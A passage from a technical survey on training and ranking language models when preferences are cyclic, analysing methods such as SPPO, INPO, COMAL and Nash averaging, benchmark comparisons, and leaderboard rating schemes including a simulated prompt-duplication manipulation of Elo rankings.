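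Many published runs are also too short to show whether self-play goes in circles. Three rounds with small steps cover only a fraction of a circle. Larger steps could complete one quickly, but the optimizer rarely reaches the policy given by the formula. In the colour experiment described earlier, a language model trained by self-play on cyclic preferences ended close to the equal mix, though its training batches always included some evenly drawn colours. Cycling therefore remains a theoretical risk in full-scale training, and nobody has clearly shown that it happens.

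### How to detect it

A developer can check for cycling by saving checkpoints and comparing each one with all the earlier ones. If training is making steady progress, a new checkpoint beats all the old ones, and if training has damaged the model, it loses to most of them. In a cycle, it beats some and loses to others, in a pattern that repeats with the distance between checkpoints. In the rock-paper-scissors run, for example, the step-25 policy wins 52.6% of the time against its predecessor and 60.8% against the step-16 policy, but only 40.0% against the step-6 policy.

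Comparing every pair of 18 checkpoints takes 153 match-ups. With 800 prompts per match-up, the standard error of a win rate is about 1.8 percentage points, so the developer should rerun any match-up with a narrow loss on new prompts before concluding that there is a cycle.

A rising win rate against the latest opponent doesn't show that self-play is making progress. In the example, that win rate rises from 51.0% at the first step to 52.6% at step 25, while the win rate against the strongest opponent falls from 35.0% to 21.4%. The win rate against a fixed baseline can also mislead. In the main comparison of the Llama experiment, COMAL had the lowest win rate of the five methods against the starting model (90.4%), yet it beat each of the other four at least 60% of the time.

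The duality gap measures the problem directly, but computing it requires the strongest possible opponent. A developer can estimate it by freezing the policy and training a second model to beat it, using the methods for a fixed opponent. If the second model wins 62% of the time, the gap is at least 0.12, and it could be larger because training may have missed a better reply. For a fair comparison between checkpoints, each should face an opponent with the same starting model and training budget. People or a second judge should also check the winning responses, because the opponent may be winning through an error in the preference model rather than a weakness in the policy.

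One estimate of the gap is not enough to show whether the policy is approaching the equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors run, the policy does better against its strongest opponent at step 20 than at the start, although by then it is much further from the equilibrium. Chen and colleagues saw similar fluctuations in their simulations and therefore analysed the KL divergence from the equilibrium. For a language model, the equilibrium is unknown, so the developer cannot compute this divergence and has to estimate the gap at several checkpoints and look at the worst values.

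## How the methods compare with reward-model baselines

A method designed for cyclic preferences can beat a reward-model baseline for reasons unrelated to cycles, such as a more accurate judge, more recent samples, longer answers or better-tuned settings.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In an ideal comparison, the two preference models learn from the same labels and start from the same base model. The two policies also share a starting model, train on the same prompts for the same number of rounds, and get new samples equally often. The developer tunes both with equal effort. A final judge that neither policy trained against compares answers of similar length.

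Most of the results below come from three benchmarks that use GPT models as judges. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares answers to 805 instructions with those of GPT-4 Turbo, usually with an adjustment for length. Arena-Hard v0.1 compares answers to 500 technical questions with those of an early GPT-4. MT-Bench grades answers to 80 questions on a scale of 1 to 10. The GPT-4 models used for comparison are long out of date, so the scores are useful only for comparing training methods.

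A win rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points on AlpacaEval and 2.2 on Arena-Hard, because each benchmark has a limited number of prompts. Testing two models on the same prompts makes the measured difference between them somewhat more reliable. These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, which can produce different models even with the same method.

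### Tasks with cycles built in

In the COMAL paper's three-response game, described in the previous section, a reward model fitted to equal samples ranks C first. A policy that fully optimizes this reward always returns C and loses to A 80% of the time, while the von Neumann winner wins at least 50% of the time against any policy.

Even here, C does slightly better against an even mix of the three responses (53% to 50%), so the reward model would score higher in a test against that mix alone.

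On the control tasks of Swamy and colleagues, SPO learned from fewer samples than a reward-model method and handled noisy labels and preferences that depended on an episode's history. Handling noise or history does not require dropping transitivity. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for noisy labels. History is a problem for a reward computed from one moment at a time, but a reward model that takes the whole episode as input could account for it. SPO's test with three groups whose majority preferences formed a cycle is therefore better evidence on intransitivity.

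### Changing only the preference model

Huang and colleagues ran the best-controlled comparison on ordinary text. They trained a Bradley-Terry model, a GPM and an HRC on the same 80,000 comparisons, then used each as the judge for three rounds of SPPO. In every run, the policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and generated five responses per prompt, with the same training settings. They ran the experiment once with preference models built on Gemma-2B and once with larger ones built on Llama-3.1-8B.

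They also combined HRC with a modified algorithm, Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). The table gives percentage win rates after the third round, and those for AlpacaEval are adjusted for length.

| Preference model and algorithm | Arena-Hard, Gemma | Arena-Hard, Llama | AlpacaEval, Gemma | AlpacaEval, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 29.9 | 29.9 | 33.13 | 33.13 |
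| Bradley-Terry, SPPO | 40.9 | 43.7 | 40.08 | 40.56 |
| GPM, SPPO | 42.1 | 41.2 | 40.25 | 41.14 |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.6 | 44.6 | 43.00 | 40.62 |
| HRC, DSPPO | 46.8 | 44.7 | 44.75 | 41.90 |

The comparison between GPM and Bradley-Terry is close to a null result. On Arena-Hard, GPM is 1.2 points ahead with Gemma and 2.5 points behind with Llama, and on AlpacaEval the two differ by less than a point. These differences are small enough to be noise. On MT-Bench, the GPM-trained policies scored 7.70 and 7.55, below both the Bradley-Terry policies (8.08 and 7.99) and the starting policy (8.07).

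With Gemma and plain SPPO, HRC beat Bradley-Terry by 2.7 points on Arena-Hard and 2.9 on AlpacaEval. With Llama, the leads shrank to 0.9 and 0.06, so HRC may mostly help when the preference model's base is weak. Real cycles in people's preferences should not disappear when the judge gets larger, so if HRC's lead came from modeling them, it should have persisted with Llama.

### How much the cyclic part contributed

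The highest Arena-Hard result in the table, 46.8%, looks like the best case for modelling cycles. But DSPPO gets there by reducing the weight of HRC's cyclic part. In round t, it replaces HRC's predicted log odds with

(1 + 1/√t) · (difference in scores) + (1 − 1/√t) · (cyclic part)

| Round | Weight of the scores | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
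| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

In the first round, the judge is an ordinary reward model with its scores doubled, so its preferences are fully transitive. Cyclic preferences therefore can't explain why, with Gemma, it produced a better policy than the separately trained Bradley-Terry model did. Its policy scored 40.3% on AlpacaEval and 36.7% on Arena-Hard, against 37.4% and 32.9% for the Bradley-Terry policy.

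Doubling the scores may explain part of the difference. A score gap that meant a 73% chance of winning now means 88%, so each SPPO update is larger. HRC's scores may also be better because the model learned them together with the vectors. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects.

In the first round, the complete HRC did better than the doubled scores alone in only one of four cases, Arena-Hard with Gemma, where it scored 39.3% against 36.7%.

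Huang and colleagues also varied the schedule with the Llama preference model. Reversing it, so that the first round used only the cyclic part, gave 38.7% on AlpacaEval, compared with 40.6% for constant weights and 41.9% for the standard schedule. They take this as support for teaching the general ranking first and the finer, cyclic preferences later. A simpler explanation is that the cyclic part is a worse training signal. The standard schedule was also the best of nine tried on this benchmark, which biases its score slightly upward.

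They then trained a larger policy, Gemma-2-9B, with the small preference models. HRC with DSPPO reached 52.2% on AlpacaEval, against 48.8% for Bradley-Terry with SPPO. This is reasonable evidence that the combination of HRC and DSPPO carries over to another policy. But the preference model and the algorithm both changed, and without a run of HRC with plain SPPO, their effects can't be separated.

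### INPO with and without a reward model

*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* reports larger gains. Training started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and lasted three rounds. The paper tested most methods with each of two judges, a Bradley-Terry reward model and a pairwise model that reads both responses together.

| Training method | Judge during training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
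| None (starting policy) | None | 16.0 | 10.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Reward model | 28.3 | 24.2 |
| Iterative DPO | Pairwise model | 28.5 | 29.6 |
| SPPO | Pairwise model | 32.8 | 29.2 |
| INPO | Reward model | 37.6 | 34.7 |
| INPO | Pairwise model | 42.6 | 37.8 |

AlpacaEval scores rise by 14.3 points from the first trained policy to the last, and Arena-Hard scores by 13.6. Most of this gain comes from changing the algorithm. With the reward model as judge, switching from DPO to INPO adds 9.3 points on AlpacaEval and 10.5 on Arena-Hard, even though the training preferences are then transitive. Replacing the reward model with the pairwise model adds 0.2 to 5.0 points on AlpacaEval and 3.1 to 5.4 on Arena-Hard, depending on the algorithm.

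Removing INPO's penalty for moving away from the original reference policy turns the method into IPO repeated on fresh samples. With the reward model as judge, this version still scored 35.4% on AlpacaEval, 7.1 points more than iterative DPO. The difference in loss or tuning therefore matters more here than the regularized game.

The gain from the pairwise model needn't come from cycles either. The same paper cites earlier work in which this kind of pairwise model was more accurate than the reward model on RewardBench, and a more accurate judge should train a better policy even if its preferences are transitive. The paper doesn't report how often the pairwise model produced cycles on the sampled responses. The rate may be low, as it was for PairRM in Ahmed and colleagues' experiments.

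The procedure for choosing training pairs also differs from the theory. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight responses, and the judge compared them in a knockout tournament to find the best and the worst. Training used the pair only if the "best" response also won a direct comparison with the "worst". This takes 11 comparisons in total, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. But INPO's derivation requires two independent samples from the current policy, and the best and worst of eight are not independent samples from it, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover the policy that scored 42.6%.

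A cleaner test would fit scores to one pairwise model's predictions, then train one policy on the predictions and another on the scores, with everything else unchanged. The pairwise model's general accuracy would affect the comparison much less, because the scores would come from the same model. Separate results for prompts whose sampled responses formed a preference cycle would show whether any gain occurs where the theory predicts.

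### A training judge that cannot produce cycles

A more basic limitation of COMAL's language-model experiments is that their judge can't produce preference cycles, contrary to the previous section's description. Liu and colleagues built the judge by averaging the win probabilities of two reward models with equal weight, to imitate disagreement between annotators.

To see why, let d₁ and d₂ be the gaps between the scores that the two reward models give to y and y'. The judge's preference is

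P(y ≻ y') = ½ · σ(d₁) + ½ · σ(d₂)

This is above 1/2 exactly when σ(d₁) > 1 − σ(d₂). Since 1 − σ(d₂) = σ(−d₂), this condition is equivalent to d₁ + d₂ > 0. One response therefore beats another whenever the sum of its two scores is higher, so the preferences can't form a cycle.

Without ties, the response with the highest sum is a Condorcet winner, and the Nash policy of the original game always returns it. This judge can violate strong stochastic transitivity, and no Bradley-Terry model fits it exactly, so the choice of opponent can still matter. But COMAL's lead over the other methods is evidence about how well it optimizes, not how well it handles cycles. The same is true of the main results for ENPO and Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, which took their preferences from a single reward model.

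### Fresh samples

The COMAL experiments are more informative about how much a policy gains from fresh samples. Liu and colleagues ran DPO and IPO once over all the prompts, using responses from the starting model. For iterative IPO, they split the same prompts into six parts and sampled new responses from the latest policy before training on each part.

With Llama, iterative IPO beat the one-pass DPO policy 78.6% of the time, and so did COMAL. Against one-pass IPO, iterative IPO won 79.3% and COMAL 78.4%. Someone who compared only COMAL and DPO could easily credit the convergence theory with an advantage that ordinary iterative IPO also has. (Iterative IPO also updates its reference policy each time, which lets it move further from the starting model, so fresh samples may not account for the whole difference.)

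The one-pass methods did worse on other skills too. Accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, fell from 66.4% for the starting model to 51.0% with DPO, but only to 62.6% with iterative IPO and 63.3% with COMAL.

### When the final judge is also the training judge

COMAL's largest wins come from a test in which the judge used for training also compared the final policies. Liu and colleagues chose this setup to check how well each algorithm optimizes a known preference. They also ran standard benchmarks with GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows both sets of results for Llama.

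| Method | COMAL's win rate against it, training judge | AlpacaEval, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pass | 78.6 | 48.6 | 33.0 |
| IPO, one pass | 78.4 | 48.7 | 38.9 |
| INPO | 64.2 | 51.6 | 41.0 |
| Iterative IPO | 60.2 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| COMAL | 50.0 | 53.5 | 41.3 |

The advantages are much smaller with GPT-4 as the judge. If a single score per model explained all the results, COMAL's 78.6% win rate against DPO would imply a win rate of about 78% on AlpacaEval, where DPO wins 48.6%. COMAL won 53.5%. This estimate is rough because it treats all prompts alike, but the gap is large enough that much of the improvement was probably specific to the training judge.

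With GPT-4 as the judge, iterative IPO beats COMAL on Arena-Hard. With Qwen2.5-7B, it also beats COMAL on both benchmarks, by 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 1.5 on Arena-Hard. The Llama comparison somewhat favors iterative IPO, because Liu and colleagues used its best checkpoint but COMAL's last one.

Huang and colleagues checked their final judge, GPT-4o-mini, more thoroughly. One person compared 500 pairs of responses and agreed with it on 88%. Two other GPT models then judged the policies trained with the Llama preference models, and all three judges ranked HRC with DSPPO first, GPM second and Bradley-Terry third. This makes it less likely that the ranking is due to a quirk of one judge. But the judges came from the same company and read answers from the same trained policies, so their agreement doesn't show that a new training run would produce the same order.

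### Longer answers

Judges tend to favour longer answers, and a policy trained with a preference model that has the same bias learns to write longer answers. Huang and colleagues report that training with GPM tends to lengthen responses. With the Gemma preference models, the average length after three rounds was 2,168 tokens for GPM and 2,049 for Bradley-Terry.

Adjusting for length cut GPM's lead on AlpacaEval from 1.4 points (43.2% against 41.8%) to 0.2. It also cut HRC's lead over Bradley-Terry under plain SPPO from 5.2 points to 2.9. The Arena-Hard figures in the same study are not adjusted for length, which is a reason to discount GPM's small lead there. Length explains less of DSPPO's result, because its answers averaged 2,111 tokens, almost the same as the starting policy's 2,106.

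### Benchmarks with one fixed opponent

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each compare every model with one fixed opponent. Liu and colleagues give this as one reason COMAL didn't come first on Arena-Hard, since COMAL is designed to do well against every opponent rather than one in particular. This explanation is reasonable in general but weaker here, because the training judge had no cycles and iterative IPO's lead of 2.5 points could be noise.

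Comparing a policy with a fixed opponent can also test the Nash guarantee. A language model gives some probability to every text, including GPT-4's answers, so an exact Nash policy of the original game would win at least half its comparisons with GPT-4 according to the training judge. INPO's best policy won 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Arena-Hard uses a different judge and INPO's penalty weakens the guarantee, so this result doesn't measure the duality gap exactly. But it suggests that an 8-billion-parameter model is still far from a Nash policy after three rounds of training.

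A high score against one opponent can also be misleading. INPO's policy scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval, 42.6% to 40.5%, but 22.6 points lower on Arena-Hard. It had evidently learned to write answers that score well on AlpacaEval without becoming as capable as Claude 3 Opus.

### The summarization study of 2023

The first comparison of Nash learning with a reward-model baseline on a language task has several of these problems. Munos and colleagues trained one policy with a reward model and the others with a pairwise preference model, and PaLM 2 judged the summaries. The table gives the results for Nash-MD as the reference policy's weight in the opponent varies from 0 (plain self-play) to 1 (the starting model alone).

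| Weight of the reference policy | Win rate against the reward-trained policy | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The 59.8% win rate is the best of 12 results, counting the four policies that used moving averages. Only five of the 12 beat the reward-trained policy, and the median win rate was 48%. Picking the best result after seeing all of them exaggerates the advantage, though the good results at neighbouring weights make it less likely that the best one was pure luck.

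The policy in the last row was trained only to beat the starting model, so it should have the highest win rate in the column, but it has the lowest. The reward-trained policy, which never had this goal, won 99.0%. Training probably went badly because the opponent was too weak for comparisons against it to separate good summaries from excellent ones, so the 14.8% doesn't show that a fixed opponent is a bad target in principle.

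The second column also shows that comparing policies with a weak baseline reveals little about how they differ. The policies with weights of 0.125 and 0.625 both beat the starting model 98.2% of the time, but against the reward-trained policy, one won 59.8% of the time and the other 43.6%.

Munos and colleagues said they weren't trying to show that one approach was better. They explained that the reward model and the preference model could differ in quality, and that a real comparison would need larger experiments.

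### Independent checks

Researchers often rerun a competitor's method as a baseline, which provides a partial replication. The clearest case is INPO's penalty for moving away from the original reference policy. In the INPO paper's experiment, the penalty raised scores by 1.0 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval and 1.1 to 1.3 points on Arena-Hard. Liu and colleagues' iterative IPO is nearly the same method without the penalty. With GPT-4 as the judge, INPO beat iterative IPO only on AlpacaEval with Llama, and trailed by 2.3 to 3.1 points in the other three comparisons. The penalty's benefit therefore seems to depend on the model and the settings.

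SPPO's results also vary with the setup. In the INPO paper, where both methods used the pairwise model, SPPO was 4.3 points ahead of iterative DPO on AlpacaEval but 0.4 points behind on Arena-Hard. Scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the starting models and judges differ. For example, HRC scored 44.75% on AlpacaEval and INPO scored 42.6%, but this isn't evidence that HRC is better. Huang and colleagues started HRC from a newer Llama model and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and their policy scored 33.1% before this training, compared with 16.0% for INPO's.

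The chat policies in these experiments have at most nine billion parameters. HRC's results with the stronger judge are slight evidence that a larger model may gain less from a different preference model. But a larger model may also produce enough good but different answers for preference cycles among those answers to matter more. Finding out which is true would require a comparison at that scale, with the same labels and algorithm on both sides.

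## Ranking AI models when head-to-head results are cyclic

Leaderboards compare finished models, and the results of those comparisons can be cyclic too. Suppose the options A, B, C and D in the matrix from the section on targets are AI models. A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70%, C beats A 80%, and all three beat D.

If every model plays every other equally often, C leads with an average win rate of 0.683, ahead of B with 0.550. Suppose C's developer then enters three more models that behave exactly like C. B beats all four, so its average rises to 0.625. C's average falls to 0.592, because half of its games are now even contests with its own copies. B takes first place although no model has changed. (With two extra copies, B and C tie at 0.610.) The von Neumann winner still gives A a weight of 1/3, B 1/2 and C 1/6, with C's 1/6 now shared among its four copies.

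### Elo and Bradley-Terry ratings

Many leaderboards use Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. The predicted chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400))

Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. After each game, a player's rating changes by a constant, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual result and the predicted one.

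Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, prove that Elo ratings stop changing when each player's predicted average win rate equals the actual one. The same equation makes a reward model rank responses by Borda score. Elo ratings therefore depend on the other entrants, just as average win rates do. The table gives the fitted ratings relative to C when all entrants meet equally often.

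| Model | Four entrants | Three more copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| C (each copy) | 0 | 0 |
| B | −75 | +22 |
| A | −130 | −179 |
| D | −205 | −294 |

With four entrants, the ratings imply that C beats B 61% of the time, but C wins only 30% of their games. Scheduling more games against C would distort the ratings in the same way as adding a copy of C.

Copies of a model can also distort Elo ratings when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo rates A only 98 points above C and predicts that A will beat C 63% of the time.

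Cycles also occur between real Go programs. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted Elo ratings to eight programs, three of which form a cycle. A version of AlphaGo with a value network beat a version with a policy network 70% of the time, the policy version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of these three contests. An extended rating, which adds a two-number vector to each player's score, picked the right favourite in all three. This rating has the same form as the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model and is useful for predicting games, but it doesn't determine which program should rank first. Lanctot and colleagues note that it can still be manipulated by adding copies.

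### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose rating each model by how well it does against an equilibrium mix of models instead of an even mix. Their method, Nash averaging, has three steps:

1. Convert each win rate into log odds, log[P(i ≻ j) / P(j ≻ i)].
2. Find the equilibrium of the game in which two players each pick a model and the log odds are the payoffs. If there are several equilibria, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly (the one with maximum entropy).
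3. Rate each model by its average log odds against that mix.

On the four-model matrix, the weights are 0.32 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.15 for C. They differ slightly from the von Neumann winner's weights because the payoffs are log odds instead of margins. A, B and C all get a rating of 0, and D gets −0.62. Adding copies of C does not change these ratings.

Nash averaging can't rank the models it gives positive weight against each other, because in an equilibrium of this kind they all have the same average payoff. A tie is a fair description of a cycle, but it doesn't identify a single winner.

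A more serious weakness is that a small change in win rates can make the ratings jump. Suppose C beats A 50.1% of the time instead of 80%. The cycle still exists, so A, B and C tie at 0, with D at −1.09. If C's win rate against A drops to 49.9%, A beats everyone and gets all the weight. The ratings are then the log odds of beating A, which are about 0 for C, −0.20 for D and −0.41 for B. B falls from joint first to last, below D, even though B beats D head to head. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump, and prove only that the old mix remains nearly unbeatable after a small change.

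When models play tasks instead of each other, the second player picks the tasks and tries to keep scores low. Balduzzi and colleagues applied this version to 20 agents on 54 Atari games. They found that humans tied with the best agents and concluded that better-than-human performance had perhaps not been achieved. A test by Lanctot and colleagues gives good reason to doubt such conclusions. With eight agents and 54 games, the equilibrium gave weight to only four games. After they added human scores and a random player, it again gave weight to four games, but only Breakout was in both sets.

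Nash averaging may be more useful for choosing opponents than for ranking. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) used it to pick a varied set of evaluation teams from ten trained earlier, in a setting with no human or hand-written baseline to test against.

### α-Rank

α-Rank, introduced by Omidshafiei and colleagues in 2019, replaces the equilibrium with a process that moves from model to model. In its simplest form, everyone starts with one model, and a randomly chosen challenger appears. If the challenger wins the head-to-head contest, everyone switches to it, and then another challenger appears. A parameter α controls how reliably the better model takes over. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's rating as its share of the process's long-run distribution.

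If the better model in each pair always takes over, the process on the four-model matrix goes from A to C to B and back to A. It spends a third of its time on each of these three models and none on D. The result depends only on which model wins each pairing, so a 51% win rate counts as much as a 95% win rate.

Unlike Nash averaging, this process is sensitive to copies. With four versions of C in the pool, four of the six possible challengers beat A, while only one beats B and only one beats any version of C. The process therefore leaves A four times as quickly as it leaves B or the group of Cs. B's share rises to 4/9, while A and each copy of C get 1/9.

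### Voting rules

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the models, so any voting rule can combine the rankings, and nobody has to decide how many points in one game equal a point in another. Nash averaging needs scores that are comparable across tasks. On raw Atari scores, it would put all its weight on the skiing game, where scores are below −10,000.

They compare nine rules, including the Borda and Copeland rules. Three others have ways of overruling part of a cycle:

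- Kemeny-Young picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise votes.
- Ranked pairs accepts the pairwise results from the most lopsided to the closest, and skips any that would complete a cycle.
- The Schulze method compares chains of wins and judges each chain by its weakest link.

On the four-model matrix, all three give the ranking B, C, A, D. They place B above A despite A's win over B, which was the closest contest in the cycle. This is reasonable if the ranking has to be complete, but readers can't tell from it that third-placed A beats first-placed B.

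Ranked pairs and Schulze are resistant to copies of a model, but Kemeny-Young is not. Each copy of B adds another vote for A over B, and with three extra copies, Kemeny-Young ranks A first.

Lanctot and colleagues favour the von Neumann winner. To get a full ranking, they remove the models in the winning mix and solve the game again for the rest. On the four-model matrix, this puts A, B and C on the first level and D on the second. They also tried the method on AgentBench, which tests 25 language models on eight kinds of task. The first six levels each contained one model, starting with GPT-4, and the seventh contained two, ChatGLM and a version of Google's Bison. Nash averaging tied GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. It used only two of the eight tasks, with 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the only task on which GPT-4 did not come first.

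The drawback of using rankings is that a narrow win on a task counts as much as a huge one. The evaluator's choice of tasks also affects the result, because a task included twice gets two votes. Lanctot and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it lets the evaluator decide which tasks matter.

They also tested the rules on Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, using 31,049 games between 52,958 people. In each of 50 random splits, they used 28,049 games to rank the players and predicted the order of finish in the other 3,000. The Copeland rule made the fewest errors and did significantly better than Elo, while Borda did significantly worse. The average player took part in about four games, and fewer than one pair of players in 2,000 met, so the test mostly measures how well a rule handles missing data and doesn't show that cycles caused the differences.

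### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Finding the best Kemeny-Young ranking is slow, because the number of possible rankings grows so quickly. For 16 models there are about 21 trillion. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) replaces this search with ratings that a computer can adjust gradually:

loss(r) = Σ σ((r_b − r_a)/τ), summed over every vote that places a above b

The loss is close to 0 when the ratings agree with a vote by a wide margin and close to 1 when they contradict it by a wide margin. A small temperature τ makes the loss approximate a count of contradicted votes. The Bradley-Terry loss is unbounded, so a single win by a much lower-rated model can change the ratings substantially.

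If there is a Condorcet winner, the method always gives it the highest rating, but Elo sometimes doesn't. In the first section's example with five judges, Elo would put B first even though A beats both others. Across 865 sets of rankings from the PrefLib archive, the method on average ordered between 0% and 4.3% of pairs differently from the best Kemeny-Young ranking.

The method still produces a complete order when the data contain a cycle. At low temperatures, as with Kemeny-Young, adding copies of a model can change the ranking. The loss isn't convex, so gradual adjustment can stop at a ranking that isn't the best one.

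*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two of these methods together. It uses α-Rank to rank 16 game-playing algorithms within each game, then combines the rankings from 19 held-out games, or 360 generated ones, with Soft Condorcet Optimization. The second step uses only the order from each game, so it can't distinguish a cycle from a clear ranking in which the same algorithms have slightly different α-Rank shares.

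### Deviation ratings

Arena-style leaderboards, where users submit prompts and vote on pairs of answers, involve prompts as well as models. Marris and colleagues therefore describe evaluation as a three-player game in which two players pick models and the third picks a task. Each model player's payoff is its model's score on the task minus the other model's score. The task player's payoff is the absolute difference between the two scores, so the task player favours tasks that separate the models.

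Nash equilibria are hard to compute in games like this, and there may be many. Marris and colleagues use coarse correlated equilibria instead. Imagine a referee who draws a choice for every player from a joint distribution. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player would gain on average by ignoring the referee and always making the same choice. The deviation rating of a model is what a player would gain by always choosing it, which in equilibrium is zero or less. The algorithm finds the ratings as follows:

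1. Use a linear program to find the joint distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible.
2. Fix the ratings of the choices whose gains can't go any lower.
3. Repeat for the remaining choices until all have ratings.

The ratings always exist, are unique and don't change when somebody adds copies of a model or a task. For two players with opposite payoffs, they match Nash averaging up to a constant. If the payoffs are margins, A, B and C again tie at 0 and D gets −0.23.

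Marris and colleagues applied deviation ratings to 2024 results from LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Average scores and Elo gave nearly identical ratings, but deviation ratings tied four models for first place. Each was strong on a different task: Claude 3.5 Sonnet on code generation, Gemini 1.5 Pro on summarizing, GPT-4o on a word-grouping puzzle and Llama 3.1 405B on a task labelled "other".

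This tie arises because the method lets the task weights adapt to the models, so it is not evidence of a cycle. Each model has a numerical score on each task, and averaging those scores with any fixed task weights ranks the models without cycles. The tie is useful for showing that the winner depends on which tasks a reader cares about, but a reader who knows their own mix of tasks can just take the weighted average.

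The next table compares the methods on the four-model matrix. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Method | Four entrants | Three more copies of C |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, Elo | C, B, A, D | B, C, A, D |
| Copeland (contests won) | A = B = C, D | B, A = C, D |
| α-Rank, better model always takes over | A = B = C, D | B, A = C, D |
| Kemeny-Young | B, C, A, D | B, C, A, D |
| Ranked pairs, Schulze | B, C, A, D | B, C, A, D |
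| Nash averaging, deviation ratings | A = B = C, D | A = B = C, D |

### One baseline or a round robin

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how much AlpacaEval's rankings depend on the single model it uses as a baseline. They took 20 models on both AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes, and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of models on the AlpacaEval instructions. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. They then produced 20 rankings, each with a different model as the baseline.

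Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings. Between any two rankings, 61% of models kept their place on average. Yet the full matrix contained no cycle between models. The judge's preferences did violate transitivity on some individual instructions, from 4% for three models of clearly different quality to 8.5% for three similar ones, but these violations mostly averaged out. (A few cycles between models did appear when each comparison used a single random order.)

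A milder inconsistency remained. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o split their head-to-head comparisons evenly, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo therefore ranks higher than GPT-4o when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

The instability probably overstates the effect of non-transitivity. With a limited number of instructions, models of similar strength would sometimes swap places even if the judge were perfectly transitive. A very weak baseline makes such swaps more likely, because all the good models beat it nearly every time.

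Xu and colleagues propose comparing every model with every other in a round robin, then fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. They checked the resulting ranking against Chatbot Arena's using Kendall's correlation, which depends on how many pairs of models the two rankings order differently. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so each reported correlation can be converted directly into the number of pairs ordered differently.

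| Ranking method | Pairs ordered differently from Chatbot Arena | After adjusting for length |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval's single baseline | 35 | 17 |
| Round robin | 30 | 13 |

The round robin corrects four or five pairs, while adjusting for answer length corrects 17 or 18, so length bias was a much bigger problem for this leaderboard than the use of a single baseline. Agreement with Chatbot Arena also can't show that a Bradley-Terry ranking is right when preferences are cyclic, because Chatbot Arena itself uses Elo, according to *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026).

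Round-robin ratings don't depend on a single baseline, but they still depend on which models are included. Four of the 20 models were versions of GPT-4, so a rival that did well against that family would benefit in four matchups.

The other drawback is that the full round robin takes 190 match-ups instead of 19. To add a model with fewer match-ups, Xu and colleagues match it against opponents close to its current rating, as in a binary search. This takes about five match-ups on a leaderboard of 20 models, and in their tests it agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the full round robin did. But this search relies on the leaderboard having a consistent order. If a new model loses to one neighbour only because of a cycle, the search may never match it with the models whose results would have corrected its position.

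### Repeated prompts

Anyone can submit prompts to an open leaderboard as often as they like. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack that exploits this. They used the 500 Arena-Hard prompts and answers from 17 models, and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged each pair of answers eight times. Then they added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro itself had done badly.

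Gemini 1.5 Pro started in first place, but its Elo rank had dropped sharply by the time 250 prompts had been added. Under two equilibrium methods for a three-player game like the one above, it stayed first, alone or in a tie, even with 500 added prompts. This result depends on how the method chooses between equilibria. The rankings also changed when Liu and colleagues used the ordinary maximum-entropy rule, which counts copies as separate options. They replaced it with an entropy measure that treats similar options as one, so that exact copies have no effect and near-copies have a gradual one.

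The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but the attack was large. Once there were 250 hostile prompts, they made up a third of all prompts. The model in first place was also the judge, and the paper acknowledges that the starting order may partly reflect that model's preference for its own answers. Because the experiment copied prompts and used a language model's verdicts, it does not estimate how often people's votes on a real arena produce cycles between models.

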